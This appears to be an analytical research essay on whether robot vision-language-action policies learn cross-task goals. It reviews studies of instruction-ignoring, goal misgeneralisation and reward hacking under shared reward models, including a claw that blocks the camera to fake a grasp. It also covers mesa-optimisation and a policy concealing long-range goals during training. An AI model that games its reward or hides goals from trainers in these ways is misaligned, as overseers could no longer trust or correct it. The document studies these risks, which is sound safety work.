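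Other tests show the same ordering. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gave π0 the instruction "do something" for every task. The policy succeeded 43% of the time when the objects varied and 2% when only the goal varied. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues replaced a request to put salad dressing in a basket with a string of random letters, and the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

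None of this looks like a common aim. Without an instruction, the robot puts soup in a basket in one scene and a bowl on a plate in another. Each could be a reasonable guess at an ambiguous request. But when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do the task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts, which is hard to call a reasonable guess about anything. (Its training probably contained few prohibitions, if any.)

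### When the instruction names another task

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept LIBERO's scenes but changed the instructions to request other tasks that the robot could do there. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the scene's original task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%.

They then removed the original task's object in one suite, and π0.5's success at the requested task rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The robot could often do what people asked, but the familiar object distracted it.

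Good scores on reworded instructions are weak evidence that a policy follows them. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports that on LIBERO-PRO, X-VLA succeeded 83% of the time when only the wording changed and 16% when the task changed. A policy that always did the usual task, whatever the instruction, would show the same kind of drop.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is a video-game agent rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level. π0.5 behaves rather like this in Fang and colleagues' test, since it competently finishes a task that nobody requested.

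In the earlier formula, a policy's score for an action combines q, which depends on the instruction, with u, which doesn't. This result shows that a large u doesn't make a policy unified. These policies have a large u because they favour the scene's usual object whatever the instruction, but that object is soup in one scene and a bowl in the next. A unified agent would need a u that favours the same outcome across scenes as well as instructions.

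Fang and colleagues use something close to this split to make policies more obedient. They compute one action chunk with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

action = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

A value of ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence. With a separately trained vision-only model supplying a_without, π0.5's success at requested tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and its completion of the original tasks fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. This weakened the habit, but π0.5 still completed the original tasks more often than the requested ones.

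### Changing the request midway

An agent that cared about finishing what it had started should resist a change of instruction, and at first sight VLAs seem to. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, told π0 and π0.5 to fetch one of two identical bowls, then switched the request to the other. Both policies followed the switch in 80 of 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 control steps later, although the gripper typically didn't close on a bowl until 20 to 40 steps after that.

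When the instruction was changed between steps 12 and 42, π0.5 finished the old task 71.9% of the time, stalled 26.9%, and followed the new instruction 1.2%.

The timing suggests that the policy stops responding to each part of the instruction because its own movement has made that part redundant. The two tasks look identical at the start, but by step 10 Li and colleagues could tell which one was under way in at least 96% of cases from the policy's internal activity, computed with an empty instruction. Success after a switch also fell to about half at step 10. Changing only the destination did not affect success until much later. In the fixed-layout suite, π0.5 switched to a new destination for the same object in all 48 trials up to step 40, and began to fail consistently only once it was carrying the object towards the old destination.

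Li and colleagues also tested moving the arm after a switch. A program moved it to a position from which successful attempts at the new task usually approached their target, then returned control to the unmodified policy. π0.5 now completed the new task in 93.1% of trials and never went back to finish the old one. Returning the arm to its starting position worked nearly as well, at 90%.

A policy with a lasting commitment to the first bowl should have gone back for it at least sometimes. The policy's apparent determination was a response to the arm's position.

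### Choosing a goal and producing a movement

Some of Grant and colleagues' evidence that the vision-language part of π0.5 selects the goal comes from attempts without a real instruction. They replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, then edited the activity in that part. On the fixed-layout suite, π0.5 did the right task in 113 of 150 attempts when they added a single direction representing the missing instruction. It did so in 139 attempts with the true instruction, 12 with the filler alone, and 6 with a random direction of equal size.

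Comparable edits restored the chosen goal in every model but one of the five, OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway. In SmolVLA, disturbing the action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, whereas disturbing the vision-language part mostly made it stall. These results fit a bundle of services quite well, because the models seem to have something like a slot for the goal, which an instruction normally fills but an experimenter can also fill directly.

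Grant and colleagues' most striking figure needs more caution. When they copied the action expert's activity from one task into another, π0.5 moved as it had in the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real arm, it reached for where the object had been during recording in all 50 trials, even though they had moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres. They take this as evidence that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates.

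But the copying overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every step, so almost nothing in the camera images could still affect the movement. We would therefore expect the policy to replay the old trajectory whether or not it tracks objects when intact. Without the copying, the policy on the real arm did go to the moved object.

### Why a policy can afford to ignore the instruction

If every training scene comes with one task, reading the instruction earns a policy nothing. *LangForce* (2026) puts this in terms of information, measured in bits:

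I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction ℓ reveals about the action a once the scene v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is given the scene. With one task per scene, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. With four equally common tasks, the right side is 2 bits. If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations in a scene and another for the rest, it is only 0.29 bits, and the policy loses little by learning the common task alone. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) uses a similar bound to reach the same conclusion, that a vision-only policy can come very close to the lowest possible training loss and is simpler to learn.

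Li and colleagues prove that when the state in the middle of an episode already reveals the task, a policy that ignores the instruction has exactly the same imitation loss as one that uses it. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two losses would still be equal.

In a scene with several possible tasks, a policy needs the instruction to succeed reliably. If k tasks are equally common, a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed at most 1/k of the time. π0.5 trained on ten tasks in the fixed-layout suite's scene, and it needs the instruction to do them. It also follows the instruction there when the destination changes. But in *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) gave π0.5 destinations that it hadn't trained on in a given layout, and it succeeded in none of 260 attempts.

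Adding such tasks to the training data is less straightforward than it sounds. Hou and Zhao raised success on one altered task from 4% to 90% by training on that task alone, but a policy can do this without understanding language. When they trained on five altered tasks and one original, success on the altered tasks rose from 0% to 28%, but it fell to 4% when they added the other original LIBERO tasks. They attribute this to a basic limit on what these models can learn. However, π0.5 does well on ten tasks in one layout, which suggests that the cause was instead their small training runs, though they may also have chosen harder distinctions.

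Li and colleagues had more success with interrupted tasks. They generated 589 episodes in which the instruction changed and a program moved the arm from the old task to the new one. With imitation learning on this data and no RL, π0.5 followed 85% of mid-task switches, and a version with an added component for locating the named object followed 92%.

The policy can also learn the opposite shortcut. If an instruction always comes with the same layout in training, the policy can learn to produce one stored movement whenever it receives those words. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) recommends training each instruction in scenes that require different actions. Good training data therefore needs several scenes for each instruction as well as several instructions for each scene.

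### Instruction-following before and after RL

When a scene has only one possible task, RL, like imitation, doesn't penalize a policy for ignoring the instruction. The policy gets full reward for doing that task whether or not it uses the instruction.

In scenes with several tasks, RL penalises the habit directly, but only if the policy sometimes follows the instruction. If it reaches for the soup 90% of the time and for the requested sauce 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of including a success for GRPO to reinforce. If the policy never goes for the sauce, as π0.5 never went for Hou and Zhao's new destinations, GRPO has no success to reinforce.

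RL might have an advantage over imitation because a robot that explores will sometimes drift towards the wrong bowl and have to recover. The arm's position then reveals the task less reliably, so the instruction matters in the middle of an episode as well as at the start. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Few direct measurements exist. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT with further RL training. With reworded instructions, RIPT-VLA succeeded 80.1% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 81.5%. RL apparently changed little here, but X-VLA's scores show that rewording is a weak test of whether a policy follows instructions.

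Liu and colleagues compared RL with imitation on OpenVLA and report a moderate advantage for RL on a group of tests that includes picking whichever of two objects the instruction names. The group also includes tests with unfamiliar objects and receptacles, so better grasping could account for some of the gain.

The clearest gains come from systems in which a language model directs the robot. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) used LIBERO-PRO scenes with swapped objects or changed tasks to test a planner that directs a VLA. Imitation raised the planner's success rate from 18.1% to 65.1%, and RL raised it to 71.0%. *CaPtain* (2026) trained a language model that controls the robot by writing code, and RL added 19 points across three LIBERO-PRO suites. In both systems RL trained the part that interprets the request, so neither result shows how RL affects a VLA's own response to an instruction.

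No study appears to have given blank and conflicting instructions to the same VLA before RL, after RL on a single task, and after RL on many tasks. This comparison would be the most relevant to whether the policy has a unified objective. If joint training created a drive, the three versions should behave differently when the instruction is blank, and the version trained on many tasks should behave more consistently across scenes.

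### Habit or goal?

Obstructing a policy reveals more about what it has learned than watching it repeat a task. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they moved objects, success rates collapsed for all three models they tested, though π0.5 tolerated about twice the displacement that OpenVLA and π0 did. These policies were repeating a movement, at least in LIBERO, where the demonstrations for each task share nearly the same layout.

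RL may change this. Liu and colleagues found that RL's advantage was largest in tests of execution, including one in which the object moves during the attempt. A robot that follows a moving object is adapting its actions to reach an outcome. But the instruction in that test names the outcome, so the flexibility belongs to q.

A policy could show the same persistence in following a habit. RL in scenes with one task each might produce a robot that pursues the scene's usual object more resourcefully, whatever the user says. That would be a more troublesome form of goal misgeneralisation than grasping at air, but it still wouldn't be a drive that spans tasks. One could test for this by leaving the instruction blank and moving the usual object while the arm approaches.

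### Putting a number on goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott and colleagues propose a score for how well a particular goal explains a policy. Their method starts with a candidate utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every average level of U that some policy could reach, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it. The score is how much the best predictor of the real policy among these improves on uniform guessing. A high score means that the policy's success, as measured by U, is unlikely to be an accident.

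For a single choice among n options, the reference policies pick each option with probability proportional to exp(β · U), and

score(U) = max over β of the average of [log₂ p_β(choice) + log₂ n]

Suppose a robot can reach for any of four objects, one of which is a blue block, and U is 1 for the blue block and 0 for the rest. If the robot reaches for the blue block 85% of the time and for each of the other three objects 5% of the time, the score is 1.15 bits out of a possible 2. If it reaches for all four equally often, the score is zero.

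The three accounts of a generalist policy then predict different patterns. In a hypothetical test with many scenes and instructions, the named object, the blue block and the scene's usual object coincide only by chance, one time in four. Each robot reaches for its preferred object 85% of the time.

| Robot | U rewards the named object | U rewards the blue block | U rewards the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
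| Follows instructions | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Has a drive for blue blocks | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Follows scene habits | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |

To apply this to a VLA, researchers would have to name the candidate goals in advance, since every policy fits some reward function. They would also need the reference policies, which are easy to compute for one choice among four objects but very hard for thousands of joint movements based on camera images. Scoring only a coarse choice, such as which object the gripper touches first, avoids most of that difficulty and lets researchers estimate the policy's probabilities by counting how often it makes each choice over repeated attempts.

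The score alone wouldn't show whether the robot has a habit or a goal. A robot that reaches for the usual object and one that reaches for the usual place would score the same until somebody moves the object, so the test scenes would have to include such changes.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and finds technical and conceptual problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition. The score depends on the choice of candidate goals, options and test scenes, so a figure of 1.15 bits means little in isolation. The objection is weaker if we compare one policy before and after RL and keep those choices fixed.

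## What could still produce a drive that spans tasks?

Experiments on VLAs have found many habits but no drive that stays the same from scene to scene. But most of those models had learned only by imitation, and none had practised thousands of tasks by RL. Most theoretical arguments about whether that kind of training should produce a drive predate VLAs, so their premises need checking against what robot developers do.

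### What reward does to a policy

Drexler argues that people who expect RL to produce reward-seekers are confusing the training system with the policy it produces. The training system runs attempts, records rewards and updates the weights. A reward is information that the system uses to change the policy, not a source of value for the policy. Rewards from different tasks also don't behave like amounts of one thing. Researchers who trained agents on several Atari games couldn't simply scale the scores and add them up. They had to keep adjusting each game's scores to get useful learning signals.

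Much VLA training fits this description. RECAP sets a separate threshold for each task, and GRPO divides rewards by the spread within each group of attempts. The critics in MolmoSpaces are an exception, since each time step carries the same penalty on every task, but the policy never receives their scores as an input. Drexler's argument therefore depends mainly on the separation between trainer and policy. He concedes that developers can remove this separation, for example by giving an RL-driven system internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts.

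He also argues that gathering resources or staying in operation is a waste of effort on a task of limited scope and duration, so training can suppress it. Rewards that penalize time do this. If a robot receives 50 commands per second and a reward of −1 per time step, spending two seconds of every job moving a blue block lowers its return by 100 points each time, so RL would push against that drive. RL wouldn't push against a drive that didn't lower the return, such as a preference between two equally quick routes, or one that appeared only after the episode had ended.

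In a dispute reported in *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online forum question, the AI researcher Alex Turner makes a related argument that reward does not generally become what a trained system pursues. Instead, each update strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. If a robot earns a reward for putting a cup in the sink, training reinforces computations something like "cup in view, so reach" and "cup over sink, so open the gripper". It doesn't reinforce a thought of reward, because no such thought was involved.

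PPO and GRPO fit this account well. The account is a little less certain for VLAs than for networks trained from scratch, because a VLA starts from a model trained on web text, which includes discussion of rewards. But it is hard to see how that knowledge would help to choose the next second of arm movement.

The writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that search while they run. A simple example is best-of-N sampling, in which the critic scores 32 proposals and the robot executes the best one. This controller selects for predicted reward, but the prediction depends on the instruction, so the controller can select for reward on every task without pursuing the same outcome on any two of them.

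Even if Turner's argument is right, it rules out only one kind of drive. A tendency to lift things, reinforced across many tasks, would still be consistent with it.

### Would diverse tasks favour planning?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to expect more than habits. It calls a network a mesa-optimiser if the network searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks don't search either. But training can also produce a network that does, and nobody chooses that network's objective directly.

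Their main reason for expecting this is diversity. Suppose training has P bits of selection to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, and there are N tasks that each need completely different behaviour. Building in a search procedure that supplies x bits on whatever task comes up costs f(x), and training spreads the rest across the tasks. Each task then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

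The table uses invented figures, with P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

| Number of tasks | Best x | Bits per task with search | Bits per task without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search adds almost nothing to the total when there are ten tasks, but doubles it when there are 200. With 200 tasks, the best use of the whole training budget is to build the search procedure.

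Robot training so far fits this model poorly. All 144 tasks in MolmoSpaces were to pick something up, and practice with some objects helped with others, so the model's N was far below 144. Doing laundry, making coffee and assembling boxes differ more, but they still involve the same robot arms and the same physics.

Limits on running time also make search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues expect them to favour rules of thumb worked out during training, and an arm that needs 50 commands per second leaves little time for comparing plans. Memory would make search easier, because a network could save intermediate results. π0.5 chooses its movements from the current observation and subtask, so the short subtask text is almost the only place it could save them.

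VLAs do meet other conditions, since they have billions of weights, which gives them room for complicated procedures, and they learn from people. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require a model of how humans pursue goals, and that a network could reuse that model for its own planning. This seems to be their strongest argument as applied to VLAs, and it would apply to the base model before any RL.

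A search procedure still need not have one objective for every task, because its objective could take the instruction as an input, as a critic does. To show how a learned objective can go wrong, Hubinger and colleagues describe a maze in which all the doors are red. A system rewarded for reaching doors might learn to reach red things instead, and nobody would notice the error until the doors were a different color. For this kind of error to create a drive that spans tasks, some feature would have to accompany success under nearly every instruction, as red accompanies doors in the maze.

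### Goals that pay on every task

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, suggest as a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. An unwanted goal might correlate consistently with reward because the people or programs giving rewards make the same mistake on many tasks, because the goal concerns the feedback mechanism itself, or because many tasks happen to require it, as with acquiring resources. Ngo and colleagues accept that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations of this last kind, though perhaps not all.

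Drives to keep the gripper working, the camera view clear and the dishes unbroken could survive training on a wide range of household jobs, because all three help with most of them. The best candidate, however, is a drive to complete the instruction, since every task is designed to reward that. Ngo and colleagues point out that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than a restricted version of it. InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. A policy that had learned to follow instructions would in a sense have a single goal, but what it tried to do would depend on each request.

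Their rule also fits the scene habits in LIBERO, where doing a scene's usual task coincided with success as reliably as following the instruction did.

The argument assumes that the policy plans towards outcomes it represents internally. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks do this, and expect it to become more common as developers build more capable systems. π0.5's movements don't fit the assumption well, because when a program moved its arm partway through a switched task, it never went back for the first bowl. Ngo and colleagues also worry that a policy with long-range goals might behave well during training to protect those goals. It would have to understand that it was being trained, and there seems to be no evidence that VLAs that output only movements do.

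### A map without a destination

A robot that could achieve a wide range of long-term goals would need to know a great deal about how the world responds to its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. Their agent takes a goal as an input. The goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between sequences, and the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. From its choices alone, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

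√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose a push closes a sticky drawer 80% of the time, and δ is 0.1. The estimate is within 20 percentage points of the true rate if the agent can handle goals of 10 steps, and within 6 points if it can handle goals of 100 steps.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. In a simplified example, a researcher asks a robot to push a drawer 100 times and offers it two goals to choose from. One is met if the drawer closes on more than 80 pushes, the other if it closes on 80 or fewer, and each requires a different first movement. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to meet, so its first movement reveals which one that is. By repeating the test with different cutoffs, the researcher can narrow down the probability that a push closes the drawer.

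Current VLAs don't clearly meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything relevant and can get from any state to any other, but a robot can't unbreak a cup. It also doesn't cover agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. π0.5's poor results on chained household chores suggest that it has limited competence at goals that take many steps.

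These exceptions may not last. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model on average, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to less general agents.

None of this gives the agent a shared goal, because the researcher supplies the goal. Knowing that a cup breaks when it falls is equally useful for washing cups and for smashing them. Richens and colleagues also state that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that it plans with one. The theorem matters if a drive arises in some other way, since an accurate world model can help achieve any well-defined objective, and a robot with one could pursue an unwanted goal more resourcefully.

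### One judge for every task

A shared reward model is a more concrete way such a drive could arise. People or task-specific programs have judged success in most of the VLA experiments so far, which is expensive to extend to thousands of tasks. A reward model, which is a network that scores a robot's attempt against the instruction, can replace them. If the same model scores every task, training will reward its consistent mistakes across all of them.

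Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested two general-purpose reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, on a task where a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The common mistake was to open the upper drawer instead. They trained copies of one policy in simulation with different rewards, then tested some on a real arm without further training. In the table, "wrong drawer" counts attempts that opened the upper drawer further and failed the task.

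| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's own check | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With either reward model, the robot got better at the task but also made the mistake much more often. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen only the improvement.

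Robometer had also passed the usual test of accuracy, ranking a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were feeble attempts that were easy to mark down. It ranked a success above a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for RL that penalises the policy for moving far from its starting behaviour:

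new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its start. Suppose that 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% do very little. The judge gives the first two outcomes 0.6 and the last 0.1, and β is 0.5. The new shares are about 30%, 25% and 45%. Successes and mistakes both grow at the expense of the feeble attempts, even though the judge never prefers a mistake to a success.

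Luo and colleagues also used this explanation, along with the starting policy's attempts at stacking the correct cube, to predict in which of three arrangements Robometer training would worsen performance. Stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. To fix the problem, they re-rendered each simulated attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then scored it again. Moving the wrong drawer no longer scored as progress, and the increase in wrong-drawer attempts nearly disappeared.

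Each policy in this study learned a single task, so none could carry the mistake from drawers to cubes. But the judge had much the same flaw in both tasks, giving credit for the right action on the wrong object. A VLA trained on hundreds of tasks under this judge might become unreliable at following object names in general. That shared fault would not be a cross-task drive, because the instruction would still determine whether the robot opened something or stacked it.

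Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, come closer to a single outcome that is rewarded on several tasks. They used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to judge success. On a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, the policy's predicted reward kept rising, but the policy never completed the task. The judge often labelled the task a success as soon as the robot picked up the nut, and it made the same error on a task that required moving a can. A single policy trained on both tasks could learn that picking up the object is enough. Gumbsch and colleagues reduced such errors by having another model rewrite the judge's instructions until its judgments agreed with a few human-labelled demonstrations.

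The clearest case is an older one described by Ngo and colleagues, in which a simulated claw, trained on human judgements to grasp a ball, learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. Blocking the camera's view could work for almost any instruction. If it earned reward on every task, RL would be training a term like u, the instruction-independent part of a policy's score for an action. Nobody seems to have reported this in a jointly trained VLA.

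Inconsistent reward models make a drive that spans tasks less likely. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that vision-language reward models can give contradictory scores to the same robot movement when only the wording of the instruction changes. This is a flaw, but a policy has less to exploit in an error that depends on wording than in one that persists across wordings. Better reward models could therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be more consistent across tasks.

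### A policy that sees its own reward

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy to learn a new task while it is running. The policy has a memory and receives its rewards as an input, and training maximises its total reward over several attempts. Drexler mentions examples from 2016 in which RL produced networks that themselves worked as RL algorithms.

Suppose a robot must put parts in one of two bins but isn't told which is correct. It gets six attempts and earns one point for each correct choice. If it can't see the rewards, it averages three points. If it can see and remember them, it tries one bin, stays if that earned a point and switches if it didn't. It then averages 0.5 points on the first attempt and earns all five after that, for an average total of 5.5. Training would strongly favour this strategy, which also works for buttons or drawers because the rule "do more of whatever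 raised the reward" doesn't depend on the instruction.

This is the most direct way to train a policy to pursue reward itself, and it avoids Turner's objection because the policy now earns reward partly through computations about reward. Even so, the policy might use the reward only as evidence about what the user wants. One could test this by giving the robot a way to trigger the reward signal without doing the task.

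Current VLAs generally don't receive their reward as an input. RECAP's "positive" label and π0.7's quality and speed labels stay the same whether the robot is doing well or badly. GigaBrain-0.5M comes closer because its policy receives a predicted value that can fall when something goes wrong. Producing a drive that spans tasks this way would also require a memory of earlier attempts and a training objective that scores several attempts together.

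A robot's observations could include a reward signal by accident. If a light on the test bench turned green after each success, a VLA with a long memory could come to treat the light as informative. Developers who add memory for ordinary purposes, such as tracking which cupboards are empty, would do well to check what else it records.

### Goals held by the planner

A language model directing VLAs can fairly easily meet many of the conditions that the VLAs themselves fail to meet. It can take several seconds to compare plans, it keeps a record of what has happened, and it receives reports of success and failure. *AgenticRoboRL* has already used RL to train a planner of this kind.

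The whole system could then be an agent even if the trained movement policy (the VLA) remains a bundle of services. For example, a planner might keep sending a robot to tidy the kitchen, whatever its owner has asked for. The VLA would receive "pick up the cup" and "put the cup in the cupboard" and carry out each instruction without any drive of its own. Fixing the problem would require replacing the planner, not the VLA.

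It also matters where the planner stores the goal. If the owner once wrote "keep the kitchen tidy" and the planner saved the note, the goal is a standing request that anyone can read and delete. A goal that training had put into the planner's weights would be much harder to find. Only the second kind of goal would make the system a unified agent in the strict sense, with goals of its own, although someone watching the robot could not tell which kind it had.

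Planners may also come to control training. Le Fil Robotique's *Trouve ce que tu ne sais pas faire* (2026) describes FIND, a proposed framework in which AI agents help a VLA improve itself through RL in the real world. If such an agent chose the practice tasks, its preferences could affect what the VLA learned as well as which skills the robot used.

### Where practice is heading

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder forecasts that robots will follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then large-scale RL. He thinks that robot learning is currently in the imitation stage, and that people can't keep correcting a robot's mistakes by hand for each new task. He is highly confident that the RL will happen in conventional simulators built to copy real situations, and that the resulting policies will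 transfer to real robots.

Companies are building tools for this. World Labs, which acquired the simulation company SceniX in July 2026, describes in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) a system that turns one physical task into many controllable virtual versions. It is less certain whether the skills will transfer to physical robots. Lee notes in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) that the robotics company Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and moved it to hardware without changes, but that the approach works less well for many other tasks.

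If Vedder is right, the shared-judge route gains most. A simulator records exactly which drawer moved, so it avoids the kind of errors Robometer made. Somebody still has to write a reward for each of thousands of tasks, but AI is starting to do that. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) describes research in which coding agents build the simulations and write the reward functions for complex tasks. An agent can rewrite a reward whenever the simulated arm fails to drop a syringe into its container. O'Shei worries that the robot then optimises against the simulator's assumptions instead of real friction and sensor noise. Another concern is that a blind spot in one coding agent could recur in every reward it writes.

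A scoring flaw shared across simulated tasks would more likely produce a shared bad habit than a goal. Suppose a robot received full marks in every task for releasing objects a few centimetres above the table. It might then drop things under every instruction, but it would have no reason to seek out things to drop. The same simulators could also easily break accidental correlations by varying the scene, the objects and the instruction independently.

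Large-scale simulation would also raise N in Hubinger and colleagues' model, especially if the tasks required long plans in unfamiliar buildings. Simulation alone wouldn't add reward to a policy's observations or make the return for one task include rewards from the next.

The planner and policy may not stay separate either. Vedder describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the first publicly released vision-language model whose pretraining included both first-person human video and data from people operating robots remotely. It can control robots on basic tasks without task-specific training. A model that both plans and moves would put a planner's memory, reasoning time and world knowledge in the network that controls the arm. Engineers could no longer replace the planner or the policy to see which held a goal, or read the instructions passing between them.
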